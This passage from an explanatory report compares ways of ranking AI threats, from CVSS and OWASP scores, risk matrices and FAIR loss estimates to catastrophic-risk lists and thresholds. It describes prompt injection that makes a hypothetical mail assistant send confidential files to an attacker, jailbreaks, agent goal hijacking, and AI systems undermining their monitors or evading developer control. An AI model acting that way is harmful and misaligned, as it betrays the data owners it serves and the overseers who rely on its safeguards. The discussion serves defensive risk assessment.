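# Threat models for AI systems: ranking routine security breaches against catastrophic outcomes

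## What a threat model is, and what counts as a routine breach or a catastrophe

Threat modelling is the practice of working out who or what could do harm through a system, how the harm could happen, and what might prevent it. It is an established part of computer security, and writers on the dangers of AI have borrowed the term. Two groups now rank AI threats. Security practitioners protect the computers and data of particular organisations, and worry a good deal about leaks, fraud and chatbots that strangers can manipulate. Writers on catastrophic risk study how AI could kill large numbers of people or do lasting damage to society, and worry a good deal about new weapons, mass cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Their lists differ greatly, partly because the groups disagree about AI and partly because they define their terms differently.

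This section uses two hypothetical examples, the leak and the outage. In the leak, a retailer's AI customer service assistant, which can look up orders, sends thousands of customer records to a stranger. In the outage, attackers use an AI model to help write malicious software that spreads by itself and shuts down services that millions of people depend on.

The costs of both can be roughly estimated. The average breach costs $4.99 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, a record and 12% more than the year before. The nearest precedents for the outage are WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that damaged data around the world in 2017, well before AI could have helped. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for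 NotPetya. An outage on that scale therefore costs roughly 200 to 2,000 times as much as the average breach.

To rank the threats, we need to know not only that ratio but also how often each event happens, what period to count over, and whose losses matter. If people die in the outage because a hospital lost its records, we also need a way to compare deaths with dollars. Most disputes about AI threats depend on one of these choices, and often the people arguing have not noticed that they chose differently.

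### Two meanings of "threat model"

Security practitioners build a threat model around a particular thing they want to protect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary describes *threat modeling* as a risk assessment that covers "the attack and defense sides" of, for example, a piece of data, an application or a machine. For the retailer's assistant, an engineer would first list the likely adversaries, such as a dismissed employee or a fraudster with a customer account. The engineer would then list the paths an attack could take. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the assistant reads, such as an email, so that the assistant follows them. Finally, the engineer would list the defences, such as limits on which records the assistant can open, and look for paths that no defence covers.

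Writers on AI risk usually use "threat model" in a different sense. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, define it as a step-by-step account of how something an AI system can do leads to damage, with some idea of the size and probability of that damage. They sort these accounts by the type of attack, the AI capability that makes it possible, the actor who carries it out and the outcome. In their own threat model, the attack is a worm that damages data, the capability is writing unusually powerful code for breaking into widely used software, the actor could be anyone, and the outcome is economic damage above $1 billion. It does not describe any particular company's network. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term in the same way. For each dangerous capability that the company tracks, its staff keep a threat model that identifies possible severe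 harms and sets the level of ability at which a model would meaningfully raise the risk of them.

"Risk model" is a clearer name for this kind of account, and Halstead and Righetti treat it as a near-synonym of "threat model". Keeping "threat model" for the security sense avoids confusion, because the two kinds of document have different purposes. For example, Halstead and Righetti write that few published threat models explain how AI's cyber abilities would cause harm. An engineer whose team writes threat models for every new product could reasonably find that baffling. A risk writer who opened one of the engineer's documents would also be puzzled, because it might contain no estimate of deaths or dollars.

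The confusion carries over into ranking. An engineer asked for the worst threat will probably name an undefended path to something valuable, because a threat model helps to find such paths. A risk writer will name the chain of events that ends in the most harm. The meaning of "actor" also varies. Halstead and Righetti count each state, such as China, as one threat actor, and acknowledge that cybersecurity specialists commonly count differently. Their simplification is convenient for estimating yearly damage worldwide, but less useful to a defender who needs to know which of several state-backed teams is inside the network.

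### Target, tool and actor

AI can play three roles in a threat. It is the target when someone attacks the AI system itself, as when a fraudster uses prompt injection to get records out of the retailer's assistant. It is a tool when people use it against something else, as in the outage. It is the actor when the harmful action originates with the system, as it would if a coding agent, without being asked, planted weaknesses in the software that monitors it. OpenAI lists this under "Undermining Safeguards", one of several abilities it studies but does not yet track as closely as cyberattack or biological weapons skills.

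Breach statistics already cover both attacks on AI and attacks that use it. In the press release for its 2026 report, IBM (2026) said that more than 20% of organisations had reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. One in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, mostly through deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. These breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches, which is well within the ordinary range of breach costs.

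These roles are easier to define than to separate in a survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks and had to assign each threat to a category. They placed harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon under "weapons and cyberattacks", and harm that could come from misuse, accident or a system with the wrong goals under "dangerous capabilities". They acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. When categories overlap like this, concern about one event can raise two entries in a ranked list, and adding those entries together would count the event twice.

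Intent also separates security from safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as traditions that developed separately. Security specialists protect a system from malicious outsiders, so they assume an adversary. Safety specialists protect the outside world from the system, and the harm that concerns them may come from a fault. The leak could fall under either, since a fraudster may have planted instructions in an email or the assistant may have mixed up two accounts. The customers' records are equally exposed in both cases, but the fraudster's version fits "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks" and the mix-up fits "loss of privacy" in the list of definitions on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the companion site to the expert survey.

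Qi and colleagues show how people in the two traditions can agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about its severity. Researchers have repeatedly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Critics reply that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is naive and impractical, so it does little harm. From a security standpoint, the jailbreak is already a failure because an attacker broke a safeguard the system was supposed to have. A practical argument for the security view is that defenders who learn to protect safeguards on weak models will be better prepared when stronger ones arrive. Still, most of these jailbreaks would rank low by present harm.

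Probabilities are also less useful when there is an adversary. Qi and colleagues note that many safety problems come down to minimising average loss over fairly stable conditions. If *L* is the loss and *d* the design, the engineer chooses the *d* that minimises the average of *L*(*d*). In security, an opponent chooses the attack *a* after seeing the design, so the engineer chooses the *d* that minimises the largest possible *L*(*d*, *a*). Last year's accident rate is a decent guide to next year's accidents, but past attack rates are a weaker guide to future attacks because attackers move to whatever works.

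Security and safety overlap, however. A successful attack on an AI system can make it behave dangerously towards everyone around it, so Qi and colleagues say that safety often requires security.

### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Likelihood is the probability that an event happens in a stated period, and severity is the harm it does if it happens. The expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, advises organisations to prioritise risks in roughly this way. Tail risk is the part of the expected loss that comes from rare, very large events.

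Suppose an economy has 10,000 firms, and every year 200 of them suffer a leak that costs $5 million. Leaks then cost $1 billion a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an outage that costs $100 billion. The expected loss from the outage is 1% of $100 billion, which is also $1 billion a year.

| | Leaks | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 200 a year | 1% chance a year |
| Severity | $5 million each | $100 billion |
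| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss in a typical year | $1 billion | nothing |
| Share that is tail risk | none | all |

The two threats have the same expected loss, but only if the 1% annual chance of the outage is right. The firms can count their leaks from records, but the outage is rare, so its probability has to be estimated with models and judgement. If the true figure is 0.3%, the outage's expected loss falls to $300 million, well below that of the leaks. At 3% it rises to $3 billion, three times that of the leaks. A decade without an outage would do little to show which figure is right, because such a decade has a 97% chance of happening at the low figure and a 74% chance at the high one.

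The ranking also depends on whose losses are counted. A single firm in this economy has a 2% chance of a leak each year, for an expected annual loss of $100,000. If half the cost of the outage fell evenly on the firms, each would lose $5 million, which at a 1% annual chance is an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A firm's head of security would therefore be right to rank leaks twice as high as the outage when counting only the firm's own losses. The other half of the outage's cost would fall on households and public services, so no firm counts it. A government that added up everybody's losses would rank the two threats equally.

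### Where a catastrophe begins

A routine breach is a familiar kind of security failure that mainly harms one organisation or its customers, and they can repair the damage. A company cannot undo a leak of records, for example, but it can close the hole, warn its customers and pay compensation. A catastrophic outcome is harm above a stated threshold of deaths, money or lasting damage to society. Halstead and Righetti find little consensus on that threshold, and the definitions in use do differ.

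California set its threshold for a catastrophe in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). OpenAI uses two thresholds. The one in its Preparedness Framework is high, so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, while other safeguards deal with lesser harms. The one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, is much lower. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

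Forecasters set a far higher threshold for catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey, whose organisers asked about the death of more than a tenth of the world's population and, separately, about a smaller AI harm event. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that he and his colleagues on an earlier forecasting study asked about two thresholds: the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction.

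| Source and term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, average data breach | not part of the measure | $4.99 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "substantial" | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| SB 53, text from AGORA, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, "systemic risk" | more than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
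| Saeri and colleagues, "severe" | up to 1 million dead | $100 million to $10 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, "major catastrophe" | more than 10% of humanity dead, over 800 million people | no figure |
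| Karger, in 80,000 Hours, "extinction risk" | everyone | no figure |

"Catastrophic" and similar terms thus cover anything from 51 casualties to more than 800 million deaths. An AI-related disaster that killed 10,000 people would be 200 times the Californian figure for a catastrophe, and OpenAI's staff would call it severe harm. It would sit one level below catastrophic on the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, and it would be too small to count in the forecasters' main question. A reader who sees the chance of an "AI catastrophe" given as 10% in one place and 1% in another can't meaningfully compare the two without knowing the threshold each one uses.

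The two definitions also weigh deaths against money differently. SB 53's thresholds work out to $20 million of property damage for each person killed or badly hurt, while the "catastrophic" level of the expert survey works out to $100,000 for each death. Neither ratio was meant as the price of a life, but on the survey's scale a financial crash can reach the top level far more easily than a massacre can. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that the anchors at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which also counts as catastrophic on their scale, may be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts who gave the same rating may have been picturing very different events.

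The catastrophic end of the scale is also blurred. Much of this literature uses the term existential risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: a threat of premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to the potential of intelligent life. A permanent collapse of civilisation would qualify even if people survive. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that extinction alone cannot serve as the definition, since humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will become unable to support life. The definition therefore has to include when extinction happens and what people lose by it.

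The size of the harm is also only part of a threshold. Under SB 53, the harm must arise from a single incident, so a thousand separate leaks costing $5 million each would not qualify, even though they total $5 billion. The role AI plays matters too. The law counts expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where AI is a tool, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Another clause covers models that evade the control of their developer or user. A cyberattack that destroys property worth $2 billion therefore fits the definition if the attackers let a model run it on its own, but not if they supervise the model closely throughout and it never evades their control.

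## How security practitioners score and rank threats to AI systems

Security teams usually know of more weaknesses than they have time to fix, so they have to decide which to address first. Four methods are common: a severity score for a single flaw, an estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit it, a table that combines likelihood with impact, and an estimate of yearly financial loss. These methods measure different things and can rank the same threats differently.

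One example can be scored with all of these methods. A company runs an AI assistant that reads staff email as it arrives and can send files. An attacker emails the company a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends confidential files to the attacker. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes almost the same attack. The attack is hard to rule out because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. In a post by the security company ReversingLabs, Jason Soroko of Sectigo, another security company, says that every defence therefore lowers the attack's probability of success but does not bring it to zero.

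The company has two other problems to weigh against this one. Its file server has a flaw that would let anyone on the internet take over the server, and criminals regularly steal staff passwords for its cloud accounts. The company and its figures are hypothetical.

### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. An assessor first answers questions about how easy the attack is, such as whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account or a careless user. The assessor then rates the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system as none, low or high, and does the same for any other systems the attack would reach. Version 4.0 takes its scores from a table instead of a short formula. To build the table, FIRST sorted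 the possible combinations of answers into groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and derived the scores from their judgements.

The attack on the mail assistant works over the internet and needs no account or action by a user. It exposes confidential files but alters nothing and shuts nothing down, so it scores 8.7, or "high". The file server's flaw is just as easy to exploit and gives the attacker complete control, so it scores 9.3, or "critical". The stolen passwords have no score because CVSS applies to flaws in software, and here the software works as intended.

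The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, has a scoring system for AI agents that builds on CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March. OWASP starts from the idea that the same flaw is more dangerous in a system that can act by itself. The formula is:

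AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, of agent properties such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the mail assistant gets full marks for autonomy, for acting on natural language and for unpredictable behaviour. It gets half marks for its tools, use of context, patchy logs and short-term memory, and zero for the other three properties, so *F* is 5. With *T* at 0.97 and no defences, the score is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97, which rounds to 9.3, or "critical".

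This formula pushes almost every score towards the top of the scale. OWASP gives ten example attacks whose CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated critical. After the adjustment, the scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical. OWASP also tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so those seven attacks share the top rank.

The adjustment is more useful as a diagnosis. In the example with a starting score of 2.1, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goals of a long-running assistant, and the adjustment raises the score to 7.1. OWASP advises restricting what the agent can do in such cases, because patching the original flaw would barely help.

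Defences can lower the score by only about a third, because the multiplier for them has a floor of 0.67. If the company made staff approve every file the assistant sends, and this stopped 99% of attacks, the expected number of losses would fall by 99%, but the score would fall only to 6.3. OWASP chose this floor because it believes no defence can remove all the risk from an agent, and it calls the figure provisional.

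The bigger limitation is that a severity score is not an estimate of risk, as FIRST tells users of CVSS. In another of OWASP's examples, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the city's water. That scores 9.2, lower than the 9.7 given to an agent that still holds an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. The water attack loses points because the attacker needs a trusted laptop on the local network. The size of the city does not raise the score, because "high" is the top rating for a loss of service, whether the service is a municipal water supply or a small firm's website. OWASP warns that the distances between its scores do not correspond to differences in real-world harm or financial loss.

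When OWASP surveyed its own contributors in December 2025, they ranked the threats differently. They put access control failures first, closely followed by attacks on critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals, although goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten examples. The highest and lowest averages in the survey differed by only 31% of the available range.

### The chance of exploitation

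Attackers never use most published flaws, so a team that fixes flaws strictly in order of severity will spend much of its time on ones that nobody would have exploited. FIRST publishes a second number to help with this, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). For each flaw in the public CVE catalogue, a statistical model estimates

*p* = the probability that someone exploits the flaw in the next 30 days, given what is known about it today

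The model learns from records of past attacks, and FIRST updates the estimates daily.

Suppose the flaw in the file server has an EPSS score of 10%. If that 30-day chance stayed constant, the probability of exploitation within a year would be 1 − 0.9^(365/30), or about 72%. But this is the chance that someone exploits the flaw anywhere in the world. The chance that this company is among the victims could be far lower, and it depends on factors EPSS doesn't include, such as whether a firewall protects the server.

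The company built the mail assistant in-house, so its weakness isn't in the public catalogue and has no EPSS score. If the company had bought the assistant and the seller had registered the weakness, EPSS would cover it. EPSS doesn't cover stolen passwords in either case. A team that sorted its work by EPSS would therefore see only one of its three problems.

The *T* in OWASP's formula is a rough substitute for an EPSS score. EPSS can rate one flaw hundreds of times as likely to be exploited as another, while *T* varies only by a factor of two. OWASP recommends a default of 0.97 because many attacks on agents are plain sentences that anyone can copy, and because attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. This is a reasonable argument for assuming that a known attack will spread quickly, but giving every known attack the same value doesn't help a defender choose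 which to address first.

### Likelihood times impact

A risk matrix covers all three problems, because it needs only somebody's judgement. The team rates each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and multiplies:

score = likelihood rating × impact rating

Organisations draw up their own scales. This company uses the following one.

| Rating | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
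| 1 | less than once in 100 years | under $10,000 |
| 2 | once in 10 to 100 years | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | once in 1 to 10 years | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 1 to 10 times a year | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | more than 10 times a year | over $10 million |

The team expects the mail assistant to leak important files once every two and a half years, at a cost of $900,000 each time, so it multiplies a frequency score of 3 by a cost score of 3 to get 9. It expects an attacker to take over the file server once in 50 years, at a cost of $5 million, which scores 2 × 4 = 8. Stolen passwords cause trouble 12 times a year and cost $15,000 each time, so they rank first, with a score of 5 × 2 = 10.

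The team has multiplied the ratings as if they were quantities, but they are ranks. On this scale, a rating of 4 means about a hundred times as much as a rating of 2, not twice as much. The mail assistant's box includes both a $100,000 loss once a decade, which averages $10,000 a year, and a $1 million loss every year, so threats whose average annual losses differ a hundredfold can get the same score.

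Multiplying the ratings also pushes rare disasters down the list. The mail assistant and a $45 million loss that happens once in 125 years both cost $360,000 a year on average, but the matrix gives the mail assistant 9 and the disaster 1 × 5 = 5. The same happens to very frequent, very small losses, because two ratings with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, adding the ratings would be closer to correct and would give the mail assistant and the disaster 6 each.

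The top rating makes this worse because it has no upper limit, so a $10 billion loss gets the same 5 for impact as an $11 million one. That hardly matters for a team whose worst case is about $11 million. A matrix also takes little effort to make and gets people who know different parts of the business to talk to each other. But anyone who puts a worldwide outage into the same table will get a meaningless answer.

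### Annual loss

The team has already estimated how often each event happens and what it costs, so it could simply multiply those figures:

annual loss = loss events per year × cost per event

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the best-known method of this kind. It breaks both terms into parts that are easier to estimate:

loss events per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds

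cost per event = direct cost + (probability of further losses × size of those losses)

The team expects 40 emails a year with hidden instructions for the assistant and thinks 1% of them will succeed, which gives 0.4 loss events a year. Each leak costs $300,000 to investigate and repair. It also carries a 40% chance of $1.5 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, which adds $600,000 on average. The expected annual loss is 0.4 × $900,000, or $360,000.

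| | Mail assistant | File server | Stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 8.7 | **9.3** | no score |
| OWASP's score for agents | 9.3 | does not apply | does not apply |
| EPSS, next 30 days | no score | **10%** | no score |
| Matrix | 9 | 8 | **10** |
| Loss events per year | 0.4 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Cost per event | $900,000 | $5 million | $15,000 |
| Annual loss | **$360,000** | $100,000 | $180,000 |

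The company is the same in every row, but the file server ranks first by severity score, the passwords rank first on the matrix, and the mail assistant ranks first by annual loss.

Of these methods, only annual loss produces a dollar figure that a finance director can compare with the price of a fix. Recalculating it with different guesses also shows which ones affect the ranking. If 0.1% of the malicious emails succeed instead of 1%, the assistant's annual loss falls to $36,000 and the assistant drops to last place. If 5% succeed, the loss is $1.8 million. The success rate decides the ranking, but it is the figure the company knows least about, because it has a long history of stolen passwords and hardly any of attacks on its assistant.

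The cost figures are not much more reliable. If the team used IBM's average of $4.99 million per breach instead of $900,000, the assistant's annual loss would be about $2 million. But in PwC's *Digital Trust Insights Survey 2026*, only 39% of respondents said that their worst breach of the past three years had cost more than $500,000. A few breaches had cost more than $20 million, and a few events that expensive can raise the average well above the cost of a typical breach.

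An annual average also hides how much losses vary from year to year. If leaks from the assistant happen independently at a rate of 0.4 a year, the company will have none in 67% of years. FAIR analysts deal with this by giving a range for each input and simulating thousands of possible years, so that managers can see the chance of losing more than, say, $5 million. This is better than an average because it can represent rare large losses, but analysts still have to estimate how rare those losses are. The simulation also normally counts only the company's own losses, so it includes harm to others only to the extent that the company has to pay for it.

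### What the published lists put first

Few companies have the data to do all this for AI, so many start from a published list. The most prominent is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with their own tools and memory.

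| Place | Language-model applications, 2026 (place in 2025) | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency (6) | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain (3) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning (4) | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (10) | Memory and context poisoning |
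| 7 | Misinformation (9) | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (7) | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (8) | Exploitation of human trust in agents |
| 10 | Improper output handling (5) | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. The mail assistant's leak would fit all of the top three entries for language-model applications. The attacker gets in by prompt injection, the assistant has excessive agency because it can send files to strangers, and sensitive information gets out. The entries mix causes, conditions and consequences, so ranking them doesn't really compare separate threats.

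OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' judgement. For 2026 it also checked that judgement against recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP's staff and volunteers collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP chose this split so that one noisy year of data wouldn't outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

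Prompt injection, the top entry, ranked higher in the practitioner vote than in the incident record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident count alone. The reverse was true of misinformation, which covers confident wrong answers that people or other software act on. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says that practitioners ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record.

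Changing the weights can reverse the order of two threats. Suppose prompt injection came 1st in the vote and 12th by incidents, while misinformation came 9th in the vote and 2nd by incidents. I made up these places, except for prompt injection's win in the vote. With OWASP's weights, prompt injection averages 3.75 and misinformation 7.25, so prompt injection ranks higher. With equal weights, the averages are 6.5 and 5.5, so misinformation ranks higher. The same would happen with any two threats whose places in the vote and by incidents disagreed this much.

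OWASP attributes the gap to a "defence effect", meaning that security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the threat were smaller than practitioners think. Researchers could test this by comparing companies with strong and weak defences. If OWASP is right, those with weak defences should suffer many more successful attacks. The count may also be low because some thefts go unnoticed, such as when a company's assistant emails out a few files.

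Counting incidents also obscures large losses, because each incident counts once, whether it cost $1,000 or $1 billion. The rarest events are likely to be missing altogether and, as with the hypothetical outage, even a decade without one would be weak evidence about how likely they are.

OWASP (2025) credits hundreds of experts with shaping its list for agents, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list as built from real incidents. Agent goal hijack comes first, although OWASP's scoring document matches it to goal manipulation, the threat with the lowest score in that document. The last entry, rogue agents, is the closest to what writers on catastrophic risk fear. The scoring document treats it as the result of failures in access control, record-keeping and the enforcement of goals, rather than as a separate weakness.

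Some practitioners avoid ranking. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. An analyst could use it to trace the attack on the mail assistant from the first email to the theft of the files, and to look for a step where the company has no defence. ATLAS does not rank the techniques it lists. That suits building a threat model, but it leaves the team to decide which path to block first.

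### What security leaders say in surveys

The largest recent survey is PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). Between May and July 2026, the consulting firm asked 3,934 leaders in business and technology, from 71 countries, which cyber threats their organisations were least prepared to address. According to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026), half of the security leaders put attacks on AI systems among their top five. Threats to cloud services followed with 40%, breaches at suppliers and other third parties with 34%, and ransomware with 33%.

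PwC also asked security and risk leaders which AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for. Again they chose a top five, and three attacks appeared in more than half of the answers:

- 53% chose autonomous botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under the direction of AI.
- 52% chose adversarial attacks, which subtly change what an AI system sees so that it gives a wrong answer.
- 52% chose data poisoning, which plants misleading records in the data a model learns from.

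A gap of one percentage point is too small to rank these. The label "AI-enabled" is also odd, because AI is mainly the target in adversarial attacks and data poisoning, whatever tools the attacker uses. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reported that 52% of respondents called adversarial AI attacks the biggest preparedness gap, but PwC's 52% is the share who put them in the top five AI-enabled attacks.

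PwC asked about preparedness, so these results do not rank threats by danger. A company may feel unprepared for attacks on AI because they are frequent, because they are damaging, or just because it installed its AI systems last year. Ransomware could rank fourth and still cost more than any threat above it if companies have spent a decade preparing for it. Cloud threats ranked first in the previous year's survey, with 33%, and second in this one, with 40%, although changes in the questions may explain part of the difference.

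Among security and finance leaders, 84% expect their cyber budget to increase, up six points from the year before, and 58% of security leaders put AI among their top budget priorities. Muncaster lists the leading uses of AI spending as responsible governance (42%), platform hardening (38%) and supply chain security (35%). When asked what shapes their spending, 51% of respondents chose data protection and trust, 46% chose defence against AI-enabled attacks and 45% chose the security of AI and autonomous agents.

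Basic protections lag behind. Only 49% of organisations have fully implemented policies for classifying their data, and 48% have fully implemented tools to stop data leaking through the main outgoing channels. Both measures would limit what the hypothetical mail assistant could give away. Only 5% have fully implemented all seven of the data protections PwC asked about, down from 7% a year earlier.

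Security chiefs gave a different answer in a 2026 survey by Proofpoint, which sells email and data security. Their top threat was the takeover of cloud accounts, according to Pogorelec (2026), *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs*. Of those surveyed, 78% considered generative AI a security risk, and a key concern was that customer data would leak through public AI tools. But the share who thought their organisation could face an attack in the next 12 months fell to 61%, from 76% in 2025. Where organisations had lost sensitive data, the most common root cause was a malicious or criminal insider.

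The two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone can feel least prepared for attacks on AI and still expect trouble from stolen accounts. But both sponsors sell remedies for the problems they found. PwC, which offers managed security services, concludes that they "have become essential". Proofpoint's respondents worried about accounts, staff and data, which its products protect. This is a reason to pay attention to which questions the companies chose to ask, and to give the surveys less weight than records of actual losses where those exist, though it isn't evidence that either company distorted its figures.

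### What the rankings are for

Practitioners can reasonably answer most of these criticisms. They need to decide what to do this year on systems they control, and a rough list may be enough for that.

The mail assistant shows how a ranking can change while the decision stays the same. Suppose the company could make staff approve any file that the assistant tries to send outside the company. This would cost $50,000 a year in staff time and stop nine in ten leaks. On the team's estimates, it would prevent $324,000 in losses a year. If the true success rate of malicious emails were only 0.2%, the assistant's annual loss would be $72,000, and it would drop from first place to last in the ranking. The approval step would still prevent about $65,000 in losses a year, more than it costs.

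OWASP itself is moving in this direction. Alongside its scores for agents, it is developing decision trees that lead from the facts of a case to an action. Its main advice in the 2026 list is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when they do. Rescorla describes the same approach as current best practice. The approach doesn't require knowing how often attacks succeed, and it also works when the model makes a mistake without any attacker.

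Not everyone agrees on how to carry it out. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that security teams will respond by adding more and more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new each time the agent runs, and that it would be better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. That seems right for mistakes the company can undo, but quick detection is much less useful once a confidential file has reached a stranger.

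The practitioners' reply is weaker for organisations whose systems affect many people outside the organisation. If 10,000 companies used the same assistant, one successful technique could work against all of them in the same week, and no single company's estimate of its annual loss would show that. A city's water operator has a similar problem, because a shutdown would harm residents more than the operator. For such organisations, a list based on past incidents and their own costs could be a sensible guide to this year's repairs but still omit the event that matters most.

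## How writers on catastrophic risk rank threats, and the case for putting rare disasters first

Writers on catastrophic risk start from the worst outcomes they can describe and work back to what might cause them, whereas a company's security team starts from the systems it runs and asks which weakness to fix first. These writers seldom score threats numerically. Most publish a list of categories, so their priorities show mainly in what they include or leave out and where they want effort to go.

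### The main lists

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers by cause. The three worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research group in San Francisco, and their list has four entries:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as terrorists using AI to help make a pathogen.
- An AI race is competition that pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand decisions over to them.
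- Organisational risks are accidents at the developers themselves, including leaks and thefts of their models.
- Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people cannot reliably control.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't rank these threats. They call the growing power of malicious actors one of the most severe threats of the coming decades, but they want a greater share of technical work to go to rogue AI because they see controlling AI as a problem with the technology itself.

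*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups eight risks into three categories. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover damage to the labour market and to people's ability to make their own choices. The 2025 edition also covered privacy, bias and copyright, but the new one covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It therefore no longer has a heading for the hypothetical retailer whose assistant leaks customer records. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to complement the work of other bodies, such as a United Nations panel, so the omission doesn't mean they think privacy is unimportant.

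The European Union's list matters more to companies, because following it helps them comply with the law. It appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. The list specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must also consider other dangers, such as major accidents and threats to privacy, but only these four are on every signatory's list.

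| Threat | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological weapon | malicious use | malicious use | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattack by a state | AI race | malicious use | cyber offence |
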